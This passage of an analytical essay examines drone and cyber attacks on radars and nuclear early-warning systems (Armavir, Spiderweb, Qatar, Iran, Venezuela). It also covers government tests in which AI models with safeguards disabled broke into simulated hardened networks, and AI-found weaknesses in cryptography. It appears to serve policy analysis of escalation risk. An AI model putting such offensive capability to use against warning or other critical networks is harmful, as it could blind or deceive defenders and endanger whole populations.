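Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials put the number at about 20, of which 10 or 11 were destroyed, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed* (2025). CSIS counted at least eight Tu-95 bombers, three Tu-22M3 bombers and two A-50 radar planes destroyed or damaged in satellite images and videos. Only the Tu-95s belong to Russia's long-range nuclear bomber force, which had about 65 aircraft, so the confirmed hits affected roughly 12 percent of it. Bombers carry about a fifth of Russia's strategic warheads. The missiles in silos and submarines were untouched, and Russia could still have retaliated after a nuclear attack.

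Ukraine had a much clearer military reason for this operation than for the attack on Orsk, because the same bombers fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukraine. The bombers are a plain case of entanglement, since Ukraine could not destroy them without also reducing Russia's nuclear force.

Accounts differ on how much the drones did on their own. CSIS writes that they located and struck targets independently, using AI trained to recognise Russian aircraft. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) cites reports that engineers trained the software on old planes in museums so that the drones would hit weak spots. It adds that ArduPilot, a free autopilot program popular with hobbyists, kept drones on course when their pilots lost the signal.

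The SBU made the narrower claim that some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route, and that the warhead went off on contact with a designated target. Janes, the defence publisher that quoted the SBU's statement, thinks operators probably steered most of the final approaches by hand. The head of the SBU said each pilot had a particular aircraft to attack, UNN reported.

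On this evidence, people chose the targets, and software finished some of the attacks after the radio link failed, much as it does on some front-line drones in Ukraine. It is unclear whether a drone that had lost its signal could have switched to a different aircraft. If it could, those drones would come close to being autonomous weapons.

### Russia's conditions for nuclear use

Russia's published nuclear policy appeared to cover both the radar attacks and Spiderweb. The 2020 version, in force when Ukraine hit Armavir, allowed for nuclear use after an attack on critical sites if their disruption would undermine the response of Russia's nuclear forces. President Vladimir Putin approved a new version in November 2024, and the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) gives the official English text. Three of its provisions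 bear on attacks like these:

- **Paragraph 19(c)** keeps the earlier condition, on infrastructure "the disablement of which would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces".
- **Paragraph 19(e)** covers reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross the Russian border.
- **Paragraph 11** treats an attack by a non-nuclear state, with the participation or support of a nuclear one, as a joint attack by both.

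On an ordinary reading, a warning radar fits paragraph 19(c) of Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine, which covers attacks on infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. Forces need warning of an attack to launch before the incoming missiles land. But the doctrine sets no threshold for disruption, and Russia has more than a dozen such radars, so losing one might not qualify. The drones in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb would not have met paragraph 19(e), which requires aircraft to cross Russia's border, because they took off inside Russia.

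These paragraphs describe when Russia could use nuclear weapons but don't commit it to using them. The document also lists uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use among its principles. In *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) interprets the revision as an attempt to frighten NATO governments out of helping Ukraine, and does not think it made nuclear use in this war more likely.

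In practice, Russia's visible response was limited. On 3 June 2024 Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov warned of an "asymmetrical response" to the radar attacks and blamed the United States for failing to prevent them. Russia was holding tactical nuclear exercises near Ukraine at the time, but they had begun before the Armavir attack, according to RFE/RL's *Satellite Photos Show Ukrainian Drone Strike Damaged Russian Radar Station*. After Spiderweb, Putin told President Donald Trump that Russia would respond. CSIS found no public sign of a change in nuclear posture, although it judged that the attack met the condition in 19(c).

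According to CSIS, Russia tends to react mildly when Ukraine uses its own drones and more sharply when it thinks the West was involved. After Ukraine fired Western missiles into Russia in November 2024, Russia launched an Oreshnik, a new missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, at Ukraine. It fired a second in January 2026 as a warning to Kyiv and NATO, according to WTOP News' *Ukrainian drone attack in Russia kills 1 following Moscow’s intense bombardment* (2026). The radar attacks fit this pattern only if Russia's reaction depends on who it believes was responsible. Ukraine used its own drones, and Washington had objected to the attacks, but a Russian senator speculated within days that the United States might have directed them.

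### The Qatar radar, February 2026

The United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated the same day. One of its targets was the AN/FPS-132 in Qatar, a fixed radar with three faces that provide 360-degree coverage and detect ballistic missiles up to 5,000 km away. The Aviationist (2026) notes that Qatar bought the radar, in a package worth $1.1 billion in 2013, and that Qatari and American staff probably run it. Some other reports call it an American radar.

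Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that day that they had "completely annihilated" the radar, according to Defensemirror.com's *IRGC Claims Destruction of U.S. AN/FPS-132 Radar in Qatar* (2026). The published images show damage but do not confirm that the radar was destroyed. Satellite images that circulated in the first days had inconsistencies, as Massa warned at the time in *Iran strikes US radar and communication systems in the Gulf* (2026). A better image, published by the analyst Sam Lair on 3 March, shows debris from one damaged radar face on the roof of the main building and water left by firefighters. Militarnyi's *Iran Damages U.S. Strategic AN/FPS-132 Radar in Qatar* notes that the other two faces may still work. Ground photographs that Al Jazeera published in April show burnt components and wiring.

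The pictures therefore confirm damage to at least one face and probably a fire. They do not show whether the radar still works or which weapon hit it. The Revolutionary Guards said they had used a missile, while Ynetnews, an Israeli news site, cites assessments that it was probably a drone. Qatari authorities also said a drone had targeted the radar, according to Soha's *Điều nguy hiểm đến từ việc radar cảnh báo tên lửa*, so a drone seems more likely. The Aviationist dates the attack to March, but the Guards' announcement and The War Zone's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* place it on the first day of the war. No account suggests that AI selected the target. Cyber operations were also part of this war, but the damage to the radar was physical.

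Ynetnews reported that the damage shortened the warning time for Iranian launches towards Israel and Jordan, and that radars on American destroyers in the Gulf filled the gap. Missile-defence batteries in Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia also had less time to detect and intercept missiles. American satellites could still detect Iranian launches, but interceptors also need radar tracking.

The attack was part of a wider effort. ABC News' *Iran targeted US air defenses then hit aircraft and buildings* (2026), an Associated Press analysis, verified more than 115 damaging strikes on 26 sites through August and found that Iran had first concentrated on warning systems and hangars. A fuller version of the analysis, Ynetnews' *First the radars, then the rest* (2026), lists radar sites in Kuwait, Bahrain, Saudi Arabia and Jordan that Iran hit in the first two days. The target in Bahrain may not have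 been a radar, since The War Zone cites an assessment that the domes there held satellite communications equipment. Such details are hard for outsiders to check because the US government has delayed the release of satellite images.

Iran had no nuclear weapons, so an American commander who lost part of the Qatar radar had no reason to fear that the next Iranian missile would be nuclear, and the radars that watch the approaches to the United States are elsewhere. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons either, but Russia suspected that a nuclear-armed state was behind the attack on Armavir, and the damaged radars watched a route that American missiles could take. Russia also keeps forces ready to launch on warning, so it could act on a mistake within minutes.

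American policy has been ambiguous about such attacks too. Acton recalls that the first Trump administration said it might use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked American warning radars. There is no public sign that the second considered doing so after the strike in Qatar. The outcome might be different in a war between the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. The War Zone predicts that Taiwan's large warning radar at Leshan would be one of China's first targets.

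### Do the quiet outcomes show that the risk was low?

Acton argues that the radar attacks raised the risk of nuclear war for little military gain, and that even a small increase is unacceptable when the harm could be so great. He did not expect Russia to use nuclear weapons over Armavir. He thought it was more likely to make nuclear threats or put its forces on higher alert to deter further attacks, which would itself make an accident more likely. Postol is more alarmed and writes that the world may briefly have come closer to a catastrophic nuclear accident. Dmitri Alperovitch, a security analyst quoted by the Post, thinks warning sites should be off-limits.

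The opposite reading is that Russia tolerates far more than its doctrine suggests. Ukraine damaged a warning radar, attacked a second and burned nuclear bombers, and Russia answered mainly with words and more conventional bombing. The campaign against the radars that Acton feared has not visibly followed. When Ukrainian drones returned to the two cities in 2026, their reported targets were a refinery in Orsk (OSW, 2026) and an oil depot in Armavir (Censor.NET, *Consequences of UAV strike on oil depot in Armavir, Russia*, 2026).

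However, three attacks without nuclear use are weak evidence about the chance of such a rare event. If each attack (Armavir, Orsk and Spiderweb) independently had the same chance p of leading to nuclear use, the chance that none would is (1 − p)³.

| Chance of nuclear use per attack | Chance that three attacks pass without it |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 97% |
| 10% | 73% |
| 50% | 12.5% |

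A 1 percent risk of nuclear use per attack would be very high, since 50 such attacks would carry about a 40 percent chance of at least one nuclear use. None of the three attacks so far led to nuclear use, but that outcome is almost as likely if the risk is 1 percent as if it is 0.1 percent. It would take about 300 attacks without nuclear use to show with 95 percent confidence that the risk was below 1 percent. Three such attacks are evidence only against the view that nuclear use was more likely than not.

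Russia's milder reactions are somewhat more informative than this count. If Moscow had taken the damage at Armavir for the start of an American attack, it would probably have raised its alert level, but no such step became public. This is some evidence that Russian leaders can tell a Ukrainian drone attack from the start of a nuclear war, at least when no other crisis is under way and they have days to think. The evidence is limited because Russia might have raised its alert level without outsiders noticing.

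Russia's restraint after the attack is also weak evidence about the risk in the following months, when the damaged radars might have been unable to check a false alarm. At the rate in the earlier worked example, one false alarm per 10,000 hours, there is a 58 percent chance of at least one during a year in which a radar is out of service. Officers would probably dismiss most of these alarms, because they would come in calm periods or from directions that other radars still cover. A false alarm from the south would be dangerous during a serious crisis with the United States if the radar that could disprove it were not working.

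## Cyberattacks on air-defence sensors in Syria, Iran and Venezuela

An attacker can also blind a radar without damaging it, by hacking the computers and networks it depends on. Israel reportedly did this to Syria in 2007. The United States has since acknowledged cyber operations in support of attacks on Iran in June 2025, on Venezuela in January 2026 and on Iran again from 28 February 2026. The reported targets were conventional air defences, and nobody has claimed that any of them belonged to a nuclear warning system. Officials have said little publicly, and much of the detail comes from anonymous sources.

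| Operation | What officials said openly | What unnamed sources said | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria, September 2007 | Israel bombed a suspected reactor | Israel hacked or jammed Syrian radars | Whether any hacking took place |
| Iran, June 2025 | Cyber Command supported the strikes | It disrupted air-defence missiles through a connected system | Which device it attacked, and how much this mattered |
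| Venezuela, January 2026 | Cyber Command contributed "effects" to the raid | It disrupted radar and cut power in Caracas | How much was due to hacking rather than jamming or bombs |
| Iran, February 2026 | Cyber and space operations disrupted sensors and communications | Little more about sensors | Which sensors, by what means and for how long |

### Syria, September 2007

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Al-Kibar in Syria that the International Atomic Energy Agency later judged "very likely" to have been a nuclear reactor. *Operation Orchard/Outside the Box (2007)*, a case summary by the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, describes an attack on a Syrian radar site near the Turkish border, first by electronic means and then with a guided missile. Syria's whole radar network then reportedly failed until the raid was over.

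The evidence for hacking is thin. ABC News' *Israel used electronic attack in air strike against Syrian mystery target* cites American industry and retired military officials, who thought Israel had used a system similar to a US one that attacks networks from the air. *Israel's Cyber Shot at Syria* (2007) relies on unnamed analysts and an intelligence specialist. Other accounts credit jamming, and the missile that hit the radar site explains at least part of the loss of radar coverage. CCDCOE's summary draws mainly on press reports, some of which suggest that Israel fed false targets into the Syrian network. If so, Syria would be the only one of the four cases in which an attacker forged sensor data. Israel officially acknowledged in 2018 that it had carried out the bombing, but this did not settle the matter.

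### Iran, June 2025

In June 2025 American bombers struck Iran's nuclear sites at Fordo, Natanz and Isfahan. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, publicly praised the contribution of Cyber Command, the military organisation that attacks and defends computer networks. Several unnamed officials told The Record (*US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes*, 2026) that American operators had attacked a separate military system connected to the nuclear sites, which helped to stop Iran from firing surface-to-air missiles at the bombers. This spared the operators the harder job of breaking into a system inside one of the fortified sites. None of the officials would say what kind of device the operators had hit.

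One official said that military systems often depend on a "complex series of components, all working correctly". Before a battery can shoot down an aircraft, a radar has to detect it, a network has to carry the data to a command post, and the battery has to receive the order and the target's position. If any of these steps fails, the battery can't fire at the aircraft, however well it is protected.

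Some invented numbers show how much this helps an attacker. Suppose an air-defence system needs 20 components, and an attacker has an independent 5 percent chance of disabling each one:

Chance of disabling at least one = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

An attacker who had to disable one particular component would succeed only 5 percent of the time. The defender can add a second, separate chain that does the same job. The attacker would then have to break both chains, which lowers the chance of success from 64 percent to about 41 percent (0.64 × 0.64). With three chains it is about 26 percent. These gains disappear if the chains share a component, because losing it would break all of them.

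Another official told The Record that such operations can be "extraordinarily hard" against Iran, China, Russia or North Korea. *Control, Alt, Influence*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, adds that cyber operations may need years of preparation and that some targets will stay out of reach. It also says that Israeli and American action in 2024 and 2025 had severely degraded Iran's air defences. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many batteries could have fired at the bombers without the cyberattack.

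### Venezuela, January 2026

On 3 January 2026 American forces flew into Caracas by helicopter and captured President Nicolás Maduro. Caine said Cyber Command, Space Command and others "began layering different effects" to "create a pathway" for the helicopters, according to DefenseScoop. President Trump said the lights in Caracas had gone out "due to a certain expertise we have". Officials cited by The Record said cyber operations cut the city's power and disrupted air-defence radar and handheld radios.

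Both effects have other explanations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Wake of Venezuela, Nonkinetic Effects ‘at the Forefront’* reports that the force included Growlers, aircraft that jam radars. Brumfield's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes photographs and videos of serious physical damage to at least three electrical substations. US officials told The New York Times that Venezuela's Russian-made missile batteries were not connected to radar when the Americans arrived, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Air Defenses in Venezuela Failed During U.S. Operation* (2026).

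Even if the last claim is true, the radars may still have been attacked. Venezuela may have had working radars that its missile batteries could not use. In that case, blinding the radars would have protected the helicopters less than it first seemed. Louise Marie Hurel argues in RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* that the poor state of the air defences makes it hard to separate the effect of hacking from that of jamming. General Joshua M. Rudd, the head of Cyber Command, confirmed in June that it had contributed "cyber effects and intelligence" to the raid, but did not say what the effects were (*Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, 2026).

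### Iran, February 2026

The plainest official statement about sensors came two days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Caine told reporters that Cyber Command and Space Command had been the "first movers", acting before the main attack and "blinding Iran's ability to see, communicate and respond" (transcript in Iran Watch, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, 2026). Matishak calls this the most public acknowledgement so far of Cyber Command's part in a major operation (*Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says*).

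Caine did not name the sensors, which may have included early-warning radars. He also did not separate hacking from jamming and other methods. Shortly before the war, RUSI speculated that Iran's long-range Ghadir radars could theoretically be a target.

Caine's claim that Iran could not "respond effectively" was also overstated. Iran had lost some of its ability to see an attack coming, but it could still hit back. It damaged the large radar in Qatar on the first day, and Caine said in the same briefing that American and allied defences had intercepted hundreds of ballistic missiles.

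At the Senate Armed Services Committee's April hearing, *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations Command* (2026), the chairman said that planners had built cyber effects into all three American operations from the start. The committee had received details of the 2025 strikes and the Venezuelan raid in closed session. Rudd testified that Cyber Command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, a quarter more than in 2024.

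### Whether AI played a part

No official has publicly connected AI with the hacking in any of these operations. Rudd's written statement says that Cyber Command is using AI to improve, among other things, "exploitation", the military term for breaking into networks to gather information. Rudd wrote that many of the command's pilot projects were already "having operational impacts", but did not link any of them to a named operation.

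Budgets suggest the effort was small at the time. Cyber Command asked for $5 million for its main AI project in fiscal 2026 and $138 million for 2027, according to *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026). One official there described scattered "home brew" projects. This evidence is weak because the figures might not include classified programmes or National Security Agency tools.

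Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces in the 2026 war, credited AI with faster planning and targeting, according to GovCIO Media's *Iran Strikes Showcase American AI, Drone and Cyber Advances*. His remark does not show whether AI also helped break into radar networks, which is a different task.

### From air defences to nuclear warning

The lesson from 2025 partly applies to nuclear warning systems, which are also long chains of components in which an intruder could look for the weakest. But nuclear powers build in backups for the most important components and probably guard them better than Venezuela guarded its missile batteries. Iran's case is less reassuring, because American officials rank Iran among their four hardest cyber opponents and still say they succeeded against it.

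Faking a missile attack is harder than hiding one, because an attacker can blind a defender by breaking one link in each chain, but a convincing fake has to make separate sensors report the same missiles, on plausible paths, for several minutes while officers check. The false data of June 1980 failed such checks within minutes, though forgery would be easier for an attacker who reached the point where the sensor data merge. No official has claimed that the American operations of 2025 and 2026 showed the defenders a false attack.

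Blinding a nuclear-armed state's radars could still be enough to start a nuclear war. In February 2026 the cyber and space operations preceded the bombing, as Caine said publicly. A state that suddenly lost its radars in a crisis would therefore have good reason to suspect that bombs would follow.

Bayes' theorem, applied earlier to false alarms, also applies to radar failures. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of attack in a crisis is 1 in 1,000 per hour and that radars fail for ordinary reasons once in 1,000 hours. If only 5 percent of attacks began with hacked radars, a failure would mean about a 5 percent chance of attack. If half of attacks began that way, the chance would be 33 percent. Each operation that begins by disabling the enemy's radars therefore gives officers more reason to mistake an ordinary fault for an attack.

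Attackers also have limited control over what they break. Hurel writes that the effects of a cyberattack are much harder to scale and calibrate than those of bombing. Because of entanglement, an operation meant only to let aircraft through could also disable part of the nuclear warning system.

Erica Lonergan, a cyber specialist at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, called Iran and Venezuela "ideal use cases" for cyber support of conventional forces. She told The Record that it was good to see such operations become routine, but added, "I would not generalize from these cases" to a conflict with an adversary like China. China has nuclear weapons and, by Rudd's account, a substantial cyber force. The United States also chose the timing of all three operations, which it could not count on doing in a conflict with China.

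### Do cyberattacks escalate crises?

Most research has found that cyberattacks rarely lead to violence. A Cato Institute analysis of cyber actions from 2000 to 2016 found few aggressive attacks and concluded that "attacks do not beget attacks". Jensen and Valeriano (2019), in *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, used simulations and surveys and concluded that cyber operations can give leaders a way to respond without using force. Lonergan, writing for the Atlantic Council, found little support for the older view that cyber operations are dangerously escalatory.

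A case from 2019 fits this finding. After Iran shot down an American drone, Trump called off a strike on Iranian targets and reportedly authorised a cyberattack on Iranian intelligence as a substitute. The research on substitutes is much less informative about the cyberattacks of 2025 and 2026, which prepared the way for bombing or a raid.

Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argue that the effect of cyber operations depends on the political situation. They can relieve pressure in calmer times, but when war seems close, the ability to carry them out can give a government a reason to strike first. An Atlantic Council adaptation of the article adds that states have so far respected unspoken limits, keeping cyberattacks below the level at which they expect the victim to respond with war. The record may therefore be mild partly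 because governments chose not to make certain attacks, and interference with nuclear warning would be an obvious candidate.

The recent operations add little to this record. Iran retaliated in 2026, but it was under heavy bombardment, so its retaliation doesn't show how it would have responded to the hacking alone. Neither Iran nor Venezuela could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. The Atlantic Council's 2022 essay *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* notes that there was no experience of such operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers. It finds no basis in the research for confidence that they would be safe.

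A state may also discover an intruder before any attack. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) examines this danger in a crisis between the United States and China. Hackers who want to disable a network have to enter it in advance, and the victim can hardly distinguish this preparation from ordinary spying. Rudd says that state-backed hackers are already probing American military networks and weapons systems. In peacetime, the victim usually removes the intruder and perhaps complains. If officers found one in a warning network during a confrontation over Taiwan, they might have to assume that the network was about to fail and advise their leaders accordingly.

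## AI hacking tests and the security of nuclear warning networks

Breaking into a well-defended network used to take a team of skilled people, but in 2026 AI models began to do it on their own in tests. No published test has targeted a nuclear warning network or a simulation of one, so outsiders have to judge the danger from tests on other kinds of network and from what they know about how warning systems are structured.

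### What AI models have done in tests

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attackers and defenders. The range, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

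Designers of hacking exercises often leave a chain of known weaknesses for the attacker to find. AISI planted none in Zero Energy. The models received a goal, administrator control of the research part of the network, and had to work out their own way to it. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. The number of runs comes from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*:

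| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve runs is a small sample, but twelve successes in a row are good evidence of a high success rate. If the true rate were below 78 percent, a perfect score would have less than a 5 percent chance of happening (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). This applies only to the conditions of the test, several of which helped the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public versions from helping with attacks. The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, was watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though it did not give them any passwords. Some standard Windows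 protections were off, and the network was small, with no real users and no cloud services.

Working without internet access or human help also held the models back, and AISI thinks that larger budgets or a person steering the model could improve the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the simulated network may be more secure than many real company networks. Haigh thinks it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British companies unaided. But he does not think the test proves that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

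The missing security team matters a great deal for nuclear warning, because armed forces presumably watch those networks closely. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 100 percent on individual tasks in attacking networks and in finding and exploiting software flaws. On evasion, the skill an attacker would most need against a closely watched network, it scored 52 percent, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 percent. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra may do better.

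### How fast the models improved

Eight months before the Zero Energy result, AISI's most advanced finding involved a much easier network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, became the first to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version succeeded in six of ten.

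The later version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Of these tests, Cooling Tower is the closest to specialised military equipment because industrial control systems run machinery, unlike office networks, but it is still very different from a missile-warning radar.

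Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was so good at hacking that it withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected organisations to secure their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Finding flaws is probably the harder part of hacking a nuclear warning network, since much of the software is secret and outsiders have no list of its known weaknesses. The Astra models have since weakened doubts about AI's ability to find flaws, because in Zero Energy they found routes that AISI's designers had not put there.

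Under OpenAI's formal threshold for hacking ability, a model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI said before Astra's release that it could not rule out this level, and later rated both Astra models Critical. The rating describes what the models could do without their safeguards, and the definition does not mention nuclear systems.

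### Weaknesses in encryption

AI has also found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects data as it travels between computers. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first, did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

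Three days earlier, on 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which oversees the protection of secret American government networks, had urged the owners of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum encryption. These systems include military command and control, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, and so presumably missile warning. MeriTalk linked the NSA's call to a different discovery, a theoretical quantum attack that Anthropic had published on 30 November, but OpenAI and Anthropic say the government was also referring to their new findings. The NSA called the AI companies' discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*.

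Cryptography keeps a warning system's data secret and lets a command centre check that a message came from a particular radar and that nobody altered it on the way. The second function matters more here, because an enemy who can forge a radar's reports, rather than just read them, might be able to show the command centre missiles that do not exist.

No public evidence shows that the new findings allow this. The post-quantum standards replace "public-key" methods, which let two computers set up a secure connection without first sharing a secret, so the weaknesses probably lie in such methods. Armed forces also use secret keys distributed in advance, and links that depend only on these keys would be much less exposed. Outsiders do not know which American warning links use which method.

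Old equipment may take longer to fix. The NSA asked owners to give priority to the digital signatures that protect a device's built-in software, because some hardware is difficult or impossible to update after purchase. Technicians cannot replace a circuit in a warning satellite in high orbit. If its designers did not design it to accept new algorithms, its operators may have to rely on other protections until they launch a replacement.

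### Many sensors, few hubs

An AI model that can break into one computer endangers a warning system only if that computer is important to the system. Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) that the harm an attack can do depends on the structure of the network, and that earlier writing on cyberattacks and nuclear war neglected this.

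A network consists of nodes, such as radars and command posts, and the links between them. A node with many links is a hub. A network that sends everything through a few hubs can collapse after losing one or two, while a network of many small nodes with several routes between them keeps working after losing many of them. Governments still choose hubs for nuclear forces because hubs are efficient and easy to control, and because governments don't want many places from which someone could order a nuclear launch.

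Schneider thinks that modern sensor networks are much harder to blind than those of the Cold War, which depended on a few satellites. An attacker trying to disable many different sensors would need a separate way into each. Faking the data from one sensor would also achieve little, since software could compare it with data from the others and discard it if it didn't match.

Suppose that ten sensors watch the same area, five are enough to give a good picture, and an attacker has an independent 20 percent chance of disabling each one. The attacker has to disable at least six to blind the system, and the chance of that is about 0.6 percent. If all ten send their data through one hub, and the attacker has the same 20 percent chance of disabling the hub, the chance of blinding the system is 20 percent. A real hub would have stronger defences than a single sensor, but in this example the attacker's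 chance of disabling it would have to be more than 30 times lower to make up the difference.

The argument applies less well to missile warning than to military intelligence in general. The network Schneider describes includes spy satellites, aircraft and listening posts as well as warning sensors, and few of these can detect a missile launch. The United States has large warning radars at only a handful of sites, and some approaches may have only one radar covering them, which would make that radar worth attacking. After the drone attack on Armavir, for example, Russia may have had no other radar that could give equally early warning of missiles from the south.

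Hubs are valuable targets for several reasons. An attacker who was sure of shutting one down might be tempted to strike first, while the enemy could not see. If conventional forces use the hub too, entanglement makes it a target even in an ordinary war. A government that no longer trusted its second strike might put its forces on higher alert or give field commanders the authority to launch, either of which makes an accident more likely. Schneider sets out which danger goes with which kind of network:

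| | Few large hubs, few routes | Many small nodes, many routes |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared with conventional forces** | Highest chance of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest chance of accidental nuclear use |
| **Separate from conventional forces** | Highest chance of deliberate nuclear use | Most resilient, but least efficient and most expensive |

The table is based on how certainty affects escalation. Deliberate escalation requires an attacker who is confident of the result, and a simple, separate network with a few hubs gives the attacker that confidence. Inadvertent and accidental escalation come from uncertainty, which grows when missions overlap and nobody fully understands the network. These are hypotheses that Schneider could not test against real cases, because no cyberattack on a nuclear warning system is on record.

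### Why false data is worse than blindness

Shutting down a processing hub is difficult, and the effect may not last. Hubs should have generators and manual backups, so cutting off the electricity would blind them only briefly, which is useful mainly to a state ready to strike in that time. Schneider is more worried about an attacker who leaves the hub running and changes its data. Operators would have no outage to alert them. They also become less able to check the output as the software that combines the data grows more complex, and after discovering even a small manipulation they might distrust all of it.

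Schneider calls attacks on data both the most likely and the most dangerous kind, and expects them to lead mainly to accidental nuclear use. Whether "accidental" is the right word is open to question here, as it is for a launch on a false alarm. Schneider also reports encouraging evidence, much of it from war games, that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms, especially those that cyber weaknesses might have caused.

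A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a shared hub can weaken dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor must confirm a warning. Suppose that a satellite system and a radar each give a false warning once in 10,000 hours, for unrelated reasons. The chance that both do so in the same hour is:

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million

This is about once in 11,400 years. Now suppose that both send their data through one hub, and that once in a million hours a fault or an intruder corrupts it so that both sensors seem to report an attack. The hub is a hundred times as reliable as either sensor, but the chance of a joint false warning becomes:

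1 in 100 million + 1 in 1 million ≈ 1 in 990,000

Joint false warnings are now about 100 times as likely, and occur about once in 113 years. The hub causes almost all of them, so better sensors would hardly help. Letting officers compare the hub's picture with data directly from the sensors would help much more. Such comparisons helped in 1979 and 1980.

| Arrangement | Joint false warnings |
|---|---|
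| Two independent sensors, no shared hub | Once in 11,400 years |
| The same sensors with a shared hub | Once in 113 years |
| Sensors ten times as reliable, same hub | Once in 114 years |
| Original sensors and hub, but officers catch 99 percent of the hub's errors from direct data | Once in 5,700 years |

The first row is too optimistic, because two false warnings in the same hour would also have to show the same missiles on the same paths before anyone took them for confirmation. A hub could produce matching reports much more easily. The second row may also be misleading if the cause is an attacker, because hackers choose when to strike. They might stay quiet for years and act during a crisis, when, by the earlier Bayes calculation, officers have the most reason to believe an alarm. An average of once in 113 years would then be a poor guide to the danger during that crisis.

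Schneider offers governments two main remedies. They can build duplicate hubs, which is the safest and most expensive option, or defend a few hubs very well, which is cheaper but leaves them unsure whether the defences will hold. Schneider also recommends keeping manual ways of working, so that a damaged system loses its abilities gradually rather than all at once. Duplicate hubs would reduce the danger from false data only if they used different software or different inputs. Otherwise, both could show the same false attack.

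### Who might do it, and what would follow

An attack on a warning system could have three quite different results.

If officers notice that their warning system has been blinded, they may see it as the first step of an attack. If they do not notice because their screens still show a normal sky, they face no immediate pressure to launch. In an attack, however, their country would lose the chance to respond before the warheads landed and would have to rely on its second strike.

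A forged attack warning puts leaders under the most pressure, but it is also the hardest of the three to produce because it has to pass the officers' checks.

It takes much less to undermine trust in a warning network. Officers might find a single altered record and be unable to tell what else the intruder had changed. They could then dismiss a real warning, or their government could decide that waiting for reliable information in the next crisis would be too dangerous. An attacker could cause this loss of trust by accident, just by being discovered.

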